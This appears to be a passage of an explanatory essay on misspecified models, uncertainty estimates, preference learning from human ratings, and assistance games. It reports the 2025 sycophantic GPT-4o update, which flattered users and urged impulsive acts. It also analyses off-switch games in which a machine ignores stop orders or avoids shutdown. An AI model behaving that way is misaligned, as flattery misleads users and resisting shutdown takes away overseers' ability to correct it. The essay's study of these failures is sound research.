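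$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

where $P(y)$ is the true probability of an outcome and $Q(y)$ is the model's. The divergence is 0.020 for the 60 per cent hypothesis and 0.223 for the 80 per cent one. The difference, about 0.203, is how much the logarithm of the odds grows with each toss on average, so the odds themselves grow exponentially. In the straight-line problem, the posterior settles on the flat line at 1/3 with a noise variance of 0.099.

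Berk's abstract adds that the set may contain several models and that the posterior need not converge. If the gambler's hypotheses are 25 and 75 per cent heads, a fair coin is equally far from both. The odds in favour of 75 per cent are then $3^{h-t}$ after $h$ heads and $t$ tails. A lead of ten heads, which is ordinary after 100 tosses, gives odds of 59,049 to one. With more tosses the lead will eventually reverse, and the gambler will become just as sure of 25 per cent.

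Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much more flexible model classes, so widening the class does not in itself prevent this. But the result depends on technical conditions. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (2014) describes cases where Bayesian inference behaves worse than these theorems suggest.

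The least wrong model also depends on where the data come from. If $x$ ranges only from 0 to 1, the best line for $y = x^2$ is no longer flat but $x - 1/6$. The true value is 1 at both $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, but the line predicts 0.83 at the first point, which is fairly close, and −1.17 at the second, which is far off. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), an economics paper, covers cases where people's actions affect what they observe, so the closest model can differ from one action to another. A hospital that records the results of home visits only for patients it chose to visit may settle on a model that fits those patients but no others.

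### What deep ensembles miss

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman argue more broadly against the usual estimates in their position paper *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025, revised 2026). They divide epistemic uncertainty into five sources.

| Source | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | Even the best model in the class differs from the truth | No straight line follows $x^2$ |
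| Estimation bias | Training systematically misses the best model in the class | A penalty on large weights flattens a network's curve |
| Data uncertainty | Another sample would give another model | Another 100 points would tilt the line |
| Procedural uncertainty | Another training run on the same data would give another model | New starting weights lead a network to another curve |
| Distributional uncertainty | New cases differ from the training data | Someone uses the line at $x = 3$ |

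Model bias consists of approximation error and estimation bias, and estimation uncertainty consists of data and procedural uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues consider estimation bias the more neglected kind of bias in deep learning. This bias arises even when a network could represent the true curve, because developers have to restrain its training to keep it from memorising a finite sample, and the restraint shifts its predictions away from that curve.

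The researchers tested deep ensembles on an artificial problem with a known answer, taken from earlier research. The true curve oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left, and is simple with large noise on the right. They trained an ensemble of 10 networks and compared it with a benchmark they called a reference distribution. To build the benchmark, they drew 20 fresh datasets and trained 10 networks on each, so the spread across all 200 networks included both data and procedural uncertainty.

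The ensemble missed much of the curve on the left. Its estimate of the noise there was far too high, and its members disagreed little, so the results pointed to an unpredictable outcome when the real problem was a bad fit. The straight line failed in the same way. For a common training method that estimates a mean and a variance together, Jiménez and colleagues give the expected noise estimate as

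$$E[\hat\sigma^2(x)] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2,$$

which is the true noise plus the squared error of the predicted mean. The table gives averages over the whole test set.

| | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within the deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Variance in the benchmark | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Bias of the ensemble | 0.147 | 0.100 |

The ensemble captured about a sixth of the benchmark variance with 100 points and under a third with 500. The paper notes that the bias was often larger than the epistemic estimate, but this comparison exaggerates the gap because variance is in squared units and bias is not. Squaring the average bias gives about 0.022 with 100 points and 0.010 with 500, both still roughly three times the ensemble's variance.

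They also predicted the length of New York taxi trips. To build the benchmark, they divided 1.2 million records into 100 separate samples and trained five networks on each. The ensemble's average variance was 0.0083, against 0.0129 in the benchmark. Differences between training runs alone accounted for 0.0096 of the benchmark's variance, so the ensemble captured most of the procedural uncertainty and little else. The evidence of inflated noise was much weaker than in the artificial problem. The ensemble's average noise estimate was 0.1222, compared with 0.1218 from networks trained on all the records. Those networks may share some of the same bias, though, and nobody knows the true noise in taxi trips.

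Jiménez and colleagues conclude that current methods are "fundamentally incomplete" because no method can include bias in its estimate without access to the truth, and existing methods capture only part of the variance. "Fundamentally" seems right for bias, as the straight line shows, but too strong for variance, since their own benchmark captures both parts of it given enough data and computing power.

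They advise developers to assess bias separately, combine several methods and treat estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. Treating estimates as lower bounds suits deep ensembles better than some of the other methods they tested. With 100 data points, two approximate Bayesian methods gave variances of 2.1 and 4.2, well above the benchmark of 0.041, so those estimates were not lower bounds.

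### A way to check the disagreement

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, responds by looking for conditions under which disagreement between models can be trusted. A model is *calibrated* in the ordinary sense if, for example, 20 per cent of the cases to which it gives a 20 per cent chance turn out positive. Hoarau's *epistemic calibration* requires this to hold separately for every pattern of disagreement. Suppose three hospital models put the chance that each patient in a group will return at 10, 20 and 30 per cent. If the ensemble is epistemically calibrated, 20 per cent of that group will return.

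Let $r$ be the share who actually return, $\Delta$ the average prediction and $V$ the variance of the predictions. The average squared distance between the three predictions and $r$ is

$$(r-\Delta)^2 + V.$$

If 20 per cent return, this equals $V$, about 0.0067, so the disagreement matches the models' typical error. If 30 per cent return, it is about 0.0167, and the extra 0.01 is the squared gap between 30 and 20 per cent.

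By Hoarau's theorem, the spread of an epistemically calibrated ensemble adds no information about the outcome beyond the average. The spread therefore cannot encode bias, so Hoarau concedes the main point to Jiménez and colleagues. He calls the two papers complementary. On his reading, Jiménez and colleagues claim that epistemic uncertainty "globally cannot" be estimated because of bias, while he claims that models "locally can" be trusted where they are epistemically calibrated.

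His method estimates departures from epistemic calibration, but only for yes-or-no outcomes. On an artificial problem with two bell-shaped clusters, a Bayesian model with a straight boundary did almost perfectly because the problem matched its assumptions. He then tested models on ten photograph-classification tasks, such as telling trucks from everything else. The same Bayesian model's error was close to zero in nine tasks and 0.24 for trucks. Deep ensembles scored about 0.01. Since the measure squares differences between probabilities, even an error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of roughly 10 percentage points.

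This check is weaker than its name suggests. In the earlier hospital example, 20 per cent of a group returned, as predicted, but the rate was 30 per cent for patients living alone and 15 per cent for the others. An ensemble whose members predicted 10, 20 and 30 per cent for every patient in the group would pass, despite being wrong about both kinds of patient. Hoarau acknowledges that he averages over cases with the same predictions, whereas Jiménez and colleagues compare each prediction with the true probability for that case.

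The size of the disagreement does not affect the result either. In the formula above, $V$ cancels, leaving only the requirement that $r = \Delta$. Three models that all give 20 per cent would pass, and so would three that give 0, 20 and 40 per cent.

*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies a stricter condition: the variance must match the real variation in probabilities among cases the model does not distinguish. Checking this requires two independent outcomes for the same input. In the hospital group, the true chances of 30 and 15 per cent have a variance of 0.005. If every patient could be discharged twice under identical conditions, 4.5 per cent would return both times, rather than the 4 per cent expected if everyone's chance were 20 per cent. The check is possible when two doctors can label the same scan independently, but not for discharges, which a hospital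 can't repeat.

### A guarantee that does not need a correct model

*Conformal prediction* puts a range around a model's prediction and guarantees how often the range will contain the outcome, even if the model is badly wrong. A simple version has four steps.

1. Set aside some records that the model was not trained on, say 99.
2. Calculate how far the model's prediction is from the outcome in each.
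3. Sort these 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, $q$.
4. For a new case, give the range from the prediction minus $q$ to the prediction plus $q$.

If the new case is like the 99 others, its error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined order. The chance that it is among the smallest 90 is therefore at least 90 per cent. In general, for a chosen error rate $\alpha$, the guarantee is

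$$P(\text{the range contains } y) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With very few records, the range may have to include every possible value. At the 90 per cent level, this happens when there are only eight records.

The necessary condition is *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the cases, old and new together, would not change their joint probability. It is weaker than the common assumption that cases are independent and come from the same distribution, as *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) explains. Patient files drawn at random from a cabinet without replacement are exchangeable but not independent, because each draw changes what is left.

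The guarantee holds even for the flat line through $y = x^2$. With plenty of records, $q$ is about 0.50, so the range is from −0.17 to 0.83 for every $x$ and contains 90 per cent of outcomes overall. But it contains about 95 per cent of outcomes at $x = 0$ and only about 5 per cent at $x = 1$. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain that the usual guarantee is an average over a population, and that an exact guarantee for each individual is impossible without assumptions about the distribution. They look for useful guarantees between the two. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee also averages over the possible sets of records used to set the range, so an unlucky set can produce a range that contains fewer than 90 per cent of later outcomes.

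If later cases all have $x$ between 0.9 and 1, exchangeability no longer holds, and the same range contains only about 27 per cent of outcomes. The hospital could break exchangeability by using its own model. If the nurses visit patients with high scores and the visits work, those patients will return less often than similar patients in the old records. The analysts would then need new records, from patients who had the chance of a visit, before they could rely on the guarantee again.

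## Inferring what people want from what they do

The hospital has no record of how much good a home visit does, and its nurses and managers disagree about what the visits are for. But it knows which patients its experienced nurses chose to see on days when they could not see everyone. An analyst could infer what the nurses value from those choices, then train a system to pursue the same thing.

Inferring what people want from what they do is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers write a *reward function*, a numerical score of outcomes, and train a system to increase it. The inverse method infers the reward function from behaviour. Some engineers use it only to copy a skill, so a wrong reward function does no harm as long as the copy performs well. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are mainly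 interested in finding out what a person really wants, which requires the right reward function.

### From choices to a score

The analyst first needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how people's wants turn into actions. The most common is the noisy-choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing option $a$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta R(a))$. Written out in full,

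$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta R(b)}},$$

where $R(a)$ is the reward of option $a$, the sum runs over all the options, and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the better ones. With $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and with a very large $\beta$ they almost always choose the best. The analyst then searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

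Suppose a nurse with time for one more visit often has to choose between a patient who lives alone and a patient just out of surgery, and picks the one living alone 73 per cent of the time. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. So $\beta$ times the difference in reward between the two visits is about 1. If $\beta$ is 1, the difference is about 1, and if $\beta$ is 2, it is about 0.5. We can't tell from the choices which value of $\beta$ is right, but visiting the patient who lives alone has the higher reward in both cases.

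When a choice affects what can happen later, the analyst replaces $R(a)$ with the total reward the person could expect from choosing $a$ and acting as well as possible afterward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a *discount rate* $\gamma$ of 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9.

Developers of chatbots use a version of this model for comparisons between two responses, the Bradley–Terry model:

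$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}.$$

This is the noisy-choice model with two options and $\beta = 1$, written with $u$ (for utility) instead of $R$. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the training method built on this model, has three steps.

1. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer.
2. Developers train a *reward model* to give each response a score. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. If that probability was 90 per cent, the penalty is 0.11, and if it was 10 per cent, the penalty is 2.30.
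3. They train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

Anyone who reads the resulting scores as what people want is making several domain assumptions.

- *People's mistakes follow a known pattern.* In the noisy-choice model, people often slip between options that are nearly equal, and rarely between options that are far apart. Nobody makes the same expensive mistake every time.
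- *One stable set of preferences lies behind all the choices.* Raters agree with one another, and with themselves a week later.
- *Raters can see what matters.* Someone who cannot check a medical claim may reward the answer that sounds more convincing.

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan tested the assumption about mistakes on simulated people with various biases. They compared an observer who knew each person's bias with one who always assumed noisy choice. Some biases made the person's goals harder to infer and others made them easier, but using the wrong model reduced accuracy much more than any difference between biases did. One simulated person could look only a few steps ahead on a grid, so they walked to a nearby reward without seeing a more distant one. An observer who assumes noisy choice will conclude that the person values the nearby reward almost as much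 as the distant one, or more.

### Telling goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone is not enough to learn both people's preferences and their errors. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it.

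Suppose a patient keeps missing his physiotherapy appointments. Here are four explanations.

- He wants to recover, but he is forgetful.
- He doesn't want physiotherapy, and he acts exactly as he wishes.
- He has no preference at all and follows a fixed habit.
- He wants to attend more than anything, and always does the opposite of what he wants.

Each of the four explanations fits every missed appointment and predicts the next one. But they call for different treatment, since a forgetful patient would welcome a reminder and a contented one would find it a nuisance. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because for every pair there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching the patient in other situations would help with some milder kinds of ambiguity, but it doesn't help here, because all four explanations can be extended to cover whatever he does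 there.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a system follows, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function consistent with the observations.

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that this favours the wrong ones. Every explanation has to reproduce the patient's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The explanation that he wanted to do exactly what he did adds only a few symbols to the description. A realistic explanation is longer because it must also state in which situations he is forgetful and by how much. Preferring simplicity doesn't even rule out the reverse of the realistic explanation, in which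 he wants to stay ill and his planning works against what he wants, because reversing both his goal and his planning takes almost no extra code.

The claims about the simple explanations can be proved mathematically, provided the programming language is reasonable. The claim that the realistic explanation is much longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. In one, the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human preferences would have to include the size of every such effect.

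People do judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions, called *normative assumptions*, that they did not learn from observation alone. The hospital could ask the patient whether he wants physiotherapy, but his answer is also behaviour, and to rely on it the hospital has to assume that people usually tell the truth about their aims. That assumption is sensible, but it has to come from outside the data, and if it is wrong for some patients, more records of what they do won't reveal the mistake.

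### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Analysts choose a behavioural model knowing that it is partly wrong, so it helps to know which mistakes they can tolerate. Skalse and Abate answer this for three common models, assuming unlimited data. One of the three, *maximal causal entropy*, describes a person who balances reward against keeping their choices random. The table separates systems that only need to find the best policies from those that need to rank all policies correctly.

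| Assumed behaviour | Harmless errors when finding the best policies | Harmless errors when ranking all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best option | None | Ranking fails even if the assumption is true |
| Noisy choice | Any pattern of mistakes, if the person takes every option sometimes and the best most often | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

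Noisy choice is the most forgiving case because an observer can find the best option by seeing which one the person takes most often. Ranking everything is harder because the observer must know whether one excellent visit and one poor one are better than two middling visits, which depends on how much better each kind of visit is than the others. The observer estimates those differences from how often the nurse makes each mistake, so a wrong assumption about the pattern of mistakes leads to wrong estimates.

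A wrong discount rate and a wrong account of what actions lead to are the two main errors in describing the person's situation, and neither is on the list of harmless ones. Suppose the physiotherapy patient spends half his free hours resting, which is worth 1 to him today, and half doing exercises that will let him walk easily in three months. Choosing each equally often means that he values them equally at the time. If his discount rate is 0.5 a month, easy walking is worth $1/0.5^3 = 8$ to him. An analyst who assumes 0.9 gets $1/0.9^3 \approx 1.37$. Suppose a new treatment would let him walk easily today, but he would have to give up something he values at 2. The treatment is worth it to him, but a system using the analyst's figure would turn it down.

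The example also brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the patient's impatience counts as an error in planning. If he really does care less about his later self, the low discount rate is part of what he wants, and his choices look the same in both cases.

These theorems require *exactly* the right best policies or ranking. Skalse and Abate acknowledged that a discount rate close to the true one would presumably give a similar reward function, but left that question open. They later took it up in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) and concluded that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the reward function.

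### Small errors in the human model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan are more optimistic, although their paper, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), begins with a negative result. For any set of recorded actions that vary continuously, such as steering angles, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the analyst assumes but whose goals the analyst gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

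The argument relies on a hypothetical person who, under one particular set of goals, is extraordinarily drawn to exactly the actions in the record, and otherwise behaves as expected. The record is then strong evidence for those goals, but an analyst who doesn't know about this quirk will miss that evidence. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, which seems fair because the quirk has to match the record exactly.

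Their good news is a bound on the error. Let $\theta$ stand for the numbers that define the true reward function and $\hat\theta$ for the analyst's estimate. Under certain conditions,

$$E\big[\|\hat\theta - \theta\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the assumed behaviour, and $c$ is a constant that measures how sharply the choices reveal the goals. Halving the error in the human model therefore halves the bound. The main condition, *log-concavity*, roughly means that if raising a reward has made some action less popular, raising it further can't make the action popular again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this is false, and warn that relying on the bound in such a case could lead to catastrophically bad inference.

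They tested the idea on simulated walkers in three small grids. A walker could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or go on past pools of lava to a goal worth more, and each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in an unintended direction. The observer had to infer the goal's value. Some walkers underestimated the chance of slipping and others were short-sighted, but the observer assumed that every walker had correct beliefs and chose noisily. The error in the observer's estimate of the goal's value grew more slowly than the error in its human model.

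The researchers recorded ten volunteers playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to use these flights to infer where the pad was. Players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer that expects near-perfect flying will misjudge where they were heading. The researchers trained a network to imitate the ten players' pooled flights, then gave the observer a series of models of how people fly, ranging from near-perfect flying to this imitation. The observer's error in locating the pad shrank smoothly as the model got closer to the imitation.

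Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the plain distance between two reward functions. If one function scores two options 1 and 0, and another scores them 100 and 0, the distance is 99, although both rank the first option higher. Scores of 0.01 and 0 are only 0.014 away from scores of 0 and 0.01, although they rank the options in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate first remove all differences that don't affect the ranking of policies and put both functions on the same scale. The distance is then 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if one function is the reverse of the other. They also point out that Hong and colleagues say little about when to expect log-concavity and assume there is a single best-fitting reward function, which is false in most real cases.

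The objection is convincing for reward functions in general, but less so for the experiments, where the unknown was a single number with an obvious meaning. An estimate of a landing pad's position can only be off by a limited distance. The experiments don't show whether small errors stay small when the reward function has to cover everything a person might care about.

Better models of human behaviour should help on either view. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate list researchers who have built people's tendency to favour the near future, or their attitudes to risk, into their models. Others tried to learn the behavioural model from data and ran into significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate expect that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely right, except perhaps in very narrow settings.

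### What pooled ratings add up to

All this concerns one person, but chatbot developers pool comparisons from many raters, and the reward model's inputs don't identify who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rating but is missing from those inputs, such as the rater's income, mood or reading of the instructions. They proved that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on unlimited ratings, with every pair compared equally often, ranks options by *Borda count*. This voting rule scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options.

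Suppose a chatbot has two possible answers, A and B, and raters never make mistakes.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 1 | 0.9 | A |
| 40% of raters | 0 | 10 | B |
| Average | 0.6 | 4.54 | |

A wins 60 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher than B by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. But B is worth more than seven times as much on average, because the majority would lose only 0.1 each by getting B, while the minority lose 10 each by getting A. More ratings would only narrow the margin of error on A's 60 per cent and make the developers surer of the ranking, much as more tosses made the gambler surer of a false hypothesis about the coin.

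Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a realistic case in which a company asks its customers, mostly from well-off families, to rate a chatbot that helps with college applications. Most prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students on low incomes, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves the majority a moment's reading, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

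The comparisons don't contain the information needed to correct the ranking. If the minority valued B at 0.1 instead of 10, every comparison would come out the same, but B's average would be 0.58 and A really would be better. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone.

Less reliable raters would produce a better result here. If each rater followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference of 0.1 would lead members of the majority to choose A only 52.5 per cent of the time. The minority would choose B almost every time, so A would win about 31.5 per cent of all comparisons and B would come first. As long as mistakes follow the assumed pattern, their frequency shows how much people care, and this information is lost when careful raters make few mistakes.

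Borda count also depends on which other answers are in the test. Suppose developers add answer C, which everyone likes less than B. The majority rank the answers A, B, C and the minority rank them B, C, A. A still beats B in 60 per cent of comparisons and beats C in 60 per cent, averaging 60 per cent. B beats A in 40 per cent and C in 100 per cent, averaging 70 per cent. B is now first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The majority could return A to first place by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40 per cent. Voting theorists have long known that Borda count rewards this kind of misreporting.

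Ranking by average value is not always better, because it gives the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be quite dangerous. The choice between the two rules is political, and developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model to pooled ratings have already made it, perhaps without noticing.

### Two instructions in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for the same effect in real ratings. They used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which half the comparisons came from raters who chose the more helpful response and half from raters who chose the less harmful one. When developers pool the two halves, the instruction each rater followed becomes hidden context.

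The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

They also tried a remedy, *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A wide range indicates that hidden context may matter. Because the range is not estimation uncertainty, more ratings need not narrow it. In the "cautious" versions below, they judged each response by a score near the bottom of its range, so a response that some raters would hate does badly even if others would love it.

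| Reward model | Ratings used | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell-shaped range | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell-shaped range, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Free-form range | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Free-form range, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

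The model trained on harmlessness alone resisted jailbreaks but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Pooling the ratings produced a compromise that still preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time. The best cautious version nearly halved that rate but lowered agreement on helpfulness by 2 percentage points. Estimating a range without using it cautiously made the results slightly worse.

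The ranges did reflect the hidden context. For bell-shaped ranges, the researchers calculated that the responses themselves accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores with the helpfulness ratings, 77 per cent with the harmlessness ratings and 53 per cent with both. The low share with both would have given developers a reason to investigate, even if they did not know that the data mixed two instructions.

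The result is from 2023, and chatbots have changed a lot since. The researchers also tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them. Caution suits this dataset because the responses that divide raters are often harmful. On other data, the same caution could suppress an answer that most people need because a few dislike it.

### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days. The update was *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

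OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI reasoned that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Training on the signal also required the less secure assumption that answers people approve of help them. OpenAI now believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

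A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and the main signal $1-w$, the totals are

$$\text{candid: } 0.8 - 0.2w, \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6 + 0.3w.$$

Training favours the candid answer as long as $w$ is below 0.4. Starting from a weight of 0.3, two changes that each add 0.06 are harmless separately but together raise the weight to 0.42, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI similarly reports, in an early assessment, that each change had looked beneficial by itself. It published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal.

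The checks before release relied partly on the same assumption. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI's tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use, and users seemed to like the update. These measures could not show that approval was a poor guide to helpfulness, because they measured approval. OpenAI's other automated tests also had good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

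Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, warned that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the numbers over their impressions and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

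OpenAI writes that many people had also begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a correct spreadsheet formula has probably been helped, but one who gives it to a chatbot for agreeing that they should cut off their family may not have been, and might take months to find out. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's preferences develop over time.

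OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to its testers' impressions and to try some models on volunteers first. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it would change its training methods to steer models away from flattery. Both posts were published within days of the withdrawal, so they contain promises but no results. The promise about blocking releases addresses the cause most directly, because it lets evidence other than approval stop a launch. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) thought targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but solving the problem would take larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

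OpenAI also observed that one default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users. This problem comes from pooling raters, and separate reward models for different users would reduce it. Sycophancy would remain, because a reward model trained only on one person's thumbs-ups will still learn to favor flattery if that person rewards it.

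## Systems that are unsure of their own objective

A system that learns a reward function usually ends up with one set of scores, which it then pursues as if they were right. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants machines to stay unsure of their objective and keep learning about it from people. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* repeats three principles from his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what they are, and its evidence about them should ultimately come from how people behave. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports his claim that this uncertainty, and the need to look to people for guidance, will keep AI systems safe.

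Researchers study the proposal through *assistance games*, in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. The machine starts with a list of possible reward functions and a probability for each, and revises the probabilities as it observes the person. The designers write that list, so a machine can be very unsure which entry is right and still assign zero probability to all of them being wrong.

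### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A machine could take an action worth $U$ to a person. The person knows $U$, but the machine has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The machine has three options.

- It can *act* at once and bypass the off switch. This is worth $E[U]$, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.
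- It can *switch itself off*, which is worth 0.
- It can *defer* by proposing the action and waiting. The person then either lets it go ahead or presses the switch.

A rational person allows the action if $U$ is positive and stops it if $U$ is negative, so deferring produces $\max(U, 0)$. This is never less than $U$ and never less than 0, so the same is true of the averages:

$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],\,0).$$

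Deferring to a rational person is therefore never worse than acting or stopping. It is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values, because the person's decision, unlike a power cut caused by lightning, gives the machine new information about the value.

The argument weakens when people make mistakes. A machine that is certain of $U$ has nothing to learn from someone who might press the switch wrongly, so it does better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. If the machine's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

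$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows the action, $\pi'(U)$ is its slope, and $P(C)$ is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to defer to the person as long as the person is more likely to allow better actions. But designers can't simply make the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no basis for choosing which action to propose.

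The person also has to know enough to judge the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examines a machine that has information the person lacks. The best joint strategy can then include avoiding shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can make the machine defer even less.

### When the true value is missing

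Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the machine's probabilities match the true distribution of $U$. Suppose instead that a machine considers only two values of $U$ possible, +1 and +3, with equal probabilities, and that the person makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 2 on average, while deferring is worth only $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ because the person would stop a good action a tenth of the time. It therefore acts. If the true value of $U$ is −5, the person loses 5, whereas deferring would have led to an average loss of only 0.5.

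Now suppose the designers had listed −5 with a probability of 0.2, and the other two values with 0.4 each. The two options are then worth

$$\text{act: } 0.4(1) + 0.4(3) + 0.2(-5) = 0.6,$$

$$\text{defer: } 0.9\,[0.4(1) + 0.4(3)] + 0.1\,[0.2(-5)] = 1.34,$$

and the machine defers. The first machine was uncertain too, but only about how good the action was.

Telling the first machine to stop would not stop it. Both values on its list are positive, so it has to treat the order as a mistake. A mistake is equally likely under either value, so the machine's probabilities stay the same however often the person repeats the order. For the second machine, a single order to stop raises the probability of −5 from 20 to 69 per cent ($0.18/0.26$), and the expected value of acting falls to about −2.8.

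*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when a person's rationality is limited, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and its example shows that uncertainty is not enough. The paper assumes that the person and the machine both know the prior, which it acknowledges is unlikely in real use, and it leaves open how the results depend on that prior.

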